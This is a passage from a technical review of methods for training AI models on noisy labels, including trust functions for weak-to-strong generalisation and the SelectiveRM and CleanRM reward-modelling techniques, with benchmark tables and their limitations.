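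One of the eight algorithms, rDPO, corrects its loss for swapped labels and so needs no detector. Without cleaning, it produced lower average rewards than DPO on all four datasets, and removing the flagged pairs improved its results on all four.

The true labels in these datasets are unknown, so Yeh and Li could not measure precision or recall. Their measure of quality may also overstate how well the committee's majority vote works, if the reward model that scores the answers shares the preferences of the six that select the pairs. GPT-4o served as both a detector and the judge of the win-tie rate, but the detector that used it did not achieve the highest rate. Human reviewers largely agreed with GPT-4o's judgements in a check on 50 Anthropic-HH prompts.

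### Labels written by a weaker model

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a stronger model (the student) trains on labels produced by a weaker model (the teacher). Researchers use it to study how people might one day supervise models that are more capable than they are. The student can outperform its teacher, but it also learns some of the teacher's errors.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) describes an early filter in which the teacher answers each question several times, with the wording or the order of choices changed. The filter keeps the half of the questions on which the answers vary least. This raised the student's accuracy in 14 of 16 combinations of models and datasets, made no difference in one and lowered it in one. The filter can't detect an error that the teacher repeats every time.

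Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small neural network, called a trust function, to estimate the probability that a teacher model's answer is right. Its input is the activations in the teacher's last layer at the end of the answer. They train it on a dataset with known answers, then use it to rank the teacher's answers on another dataset and keep the top ones. In the tests of world knowledge, for example, they trained it on one large set of multiple-choice questions and used it to rank answers to five other sets.

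Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure success by how much of the benefit of correct labels the student recovers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one student scored 10.9% before training, 22.0% after training on the filtered labels, and 22.9% after training on the same number of correct labels. It therefore recovered 11.1 of the 12.0 points gained with correct labels, or 92.5%. A recovery of 100% means that the filtered labels were as good as the same number of correct ones, not as good as correct labels for the whole dataset.

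The next table shows the purity of the kept labels and the share recovered. The ranges cover students of different sizes and, for OMNI-MATH, three teachers. The last column is for training on randomly selected teacher labels, without a trust function.

| Task | Teacher | Purity | Recovered with trust function | Recovered without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B | 98% | 93–104% | 71–87% |
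| World knowledge | OLMo2-1B | 93% | 96–114% | 12–91% |
| OMNI-MATH | Qwen3, three sizes | 68–73% | 89–93% | 73–85% |
| MATH | Gemma3-1B | 95% | 92% | −47% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B | 95% | 98–110% | 71–96% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B | 93% | 76–99% | 70–92% |

Purity, the share of kept labels that are correct, is a poor predictor of how much of the benefit a student recovers. With the smallest OMNI-MATH teacher, 31% of the kept labels were wrong, but the students recovered 91% to 93% of the benefit. In chess, purity was 93%, but the largest OLMo2 student recovered only 76%.

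Ranking the labels by the teacher's confidence is the closest equivalent of small-loss selection in these tests. It was hardly better than random selection for world knowledge, where Qwen3 students recovered 73% to 91%. The trust function has the advantage of learning from examples with known answers, but it works only on tasks of the same form as those examples. When it was trained on chess and used to rank answers to multiple-choice questions, its AUC was 0.56, close to guessing.

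#### Why a less pure set can train well

Trust functions select easy questions disproportionately often. The easiest group of OMNI-MATH problems makes up 12% of the dataset but 57% of the problems selected with the smallest teacher. To test whether easier examples explain the benefit, Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew random chess puzzles with the same mix of difficulty as the selected ones. The labels in this sample were about as noisy as those in an ordinary random sample.

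| Selection of puzzles | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Random, same difficulty as the trust function's selection | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Trust function | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |

Easier puzzles account for most of the gain in the smallest student (1.7 billion weights) and about a third of the gain in the next smallest. They did not help the two largest students, so something else must explain their gains.

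Some labels that count as wrong are good answers. Each chess puzzle has one official best move, and 4.7% of the selected labels differ from it, but a chess program rated many of these moves at least as strong. Replacing the differing labels with the official moves lowered every student model's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.8 points.

The OMNI-MATH students were trained with reinforcement learning, which may make wrong labels less harmful. A student writes several answers to each problem and gets a reward for those that match the label. If the label is a wrong number that the student never produces, all its answers get the same reward, and it learns almost nothing from the problem. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would not apply to mistakes that the student and the teacher share.

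Other research has found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards have little to do with correctness, so the OMNI-MATH results may overstate how much noise is tolerable. Uzunoğlu and colleagues repeated the test with a student from the Llama family, which is less prone to this effect. Training on randomly selected weak labels lowered its score from 45.8% to 43.0%, while training on labels selected by the trust function raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from correct labels. But 95% of the labels selected by the trust function were correct, so the test shows that filtering helped, not that a Llama model could learn as well from labels that are only 69% correct.

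### When the noise rate differs between answers

Two methods from 2026 assume that some answers are more likely to be mislabelled than others. Both train reward models on ratings of single answers, such as "good" or "bad", instead of comparisons between two answers.

#### SelectiveRM

The first method, SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues presented in May 2026, uses optimal transport, the mathematics of matching two sets at the lowest total cost. It matches the given labels to the reward model's predictions. The cost of matching the label of answer i to the prediction for answer j is

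cost = distance between the texts of i and j + loss of the prediction for j against the label of i

The method matches only a share κ of the labels to predictions, and the rest do not affect that training step. Suppose an abusive answer is labelled "good". The model predicts "bad" for it and for similar answers, so matching the label to any of these predictions gives a high loss. The model predicts "good" for some polite answers, but their text is too different for a close match. With κ at 80%, the method leaves out the fifth of the labels that are hardest to match, which probably includes this one.

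Small-loss selection is a special case of SelectiveRM. If each label could match only the prediction for its own answer, SelectiveRM would keep the 80% of labels with the lowest loss. Like Co-teaching, it needs an estimate of the noise rate η, because the fraction of labels it keeps, κ, should be close to 1 − η.

Pan and colleagues tested the two parts of the method separately on HelpSteer with added noise. The mean squared error was 0.083 with ordinary training and 0.080 with Co-teaching. It was 0.067 when transport used text distances but had to match every label, 0.065 when it could leave labels out but did not use text distances, and 0.063 with both parts.

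SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels agree with those of similar answers more often than wrong labels do. Pan and colleagues accept that this may fail if the errors are systematic. For example, a judge that always prefers long answers gives similar answers the same wrong label. The theoretical guarantee covers only the answers that SelectiveRM keeps, so the method may still discard useful difficult ones.

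#### CleanRM

CleanRM, from October 2026, keeps every label and corrects the loss instead. It assumes that each answer x has its own error rates, so a good answer gets the label "bad" with probability μ(x) and a bad answer gets the label "good" with probability ν(x). These rates can't be estimated from noisy labels alone, so the method also requires a small set of correct labels, 5% of the training data in the main tests. A small network learns to estimate both rates for every answer by using its estimates to undo the noise and comparing the result with the correct labels of similar answers, again by optimal transport.

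Let ℓ₁ be the loss if the answer is good and ℓ₀ the loss if it is bad. When the given label is "good", the method trains on

corrected loss = [(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

and it swaps the roles of the two classes when the label is "bad". With μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1, the corrected loss is 1.5ℓ₁ − 0.5ℓ₀ for the label "good" and 1.17ℓ₀ − 0.17ℓ₁ for "bad". A good answer gets the first label 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, so its average corrected loss is exactly ℓ₁, as if the label were always right. This requires correct estimates of the rates and a sum μ + ν below 1.

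Pan and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets with added noise that varied between answers. The next table shows R², the share of the variation in the correct labels that the reward model explains. A negative value means the model did worse than predicting the average for every answer. TrainRef, the strongest of the other methods tested, also used the correct labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
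|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Co-teaching | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| TrainRef | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM with one noise rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

CleanRM did little better than Co-teaching when it used one noise rate for all answers, so most of its advantage comes from estimating the rates separately for each answer. Co-teaching and SelectiveRM had no correct labels to learn from, so TrainRef is a fairer comparison, and CleanRM's lead over it was 0.01 to 0.05. The test also suits CleanRM, because the researchers set each answer's error rates from a model's predictions, and another network can learn such rates relatively easily.

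Better reward models also led to safer language models. On HarmBench, which tests models with harmful requests, a tuned Qwen3-8B model scored 0.67 for safety with ordinary reward modelling, 0.73 with SelectiveRM and 0.79 with CleanRM.

For a dataset of 28,000 answers, the 5% of correct labels would be about 1,400, which experts could check. On contested answers, however, what counts as correct depends on which experts are chosen. If they prefer practical help to sympathy, CleanRM treats the opposite preference as an error and corrects for it throughout the dataset.
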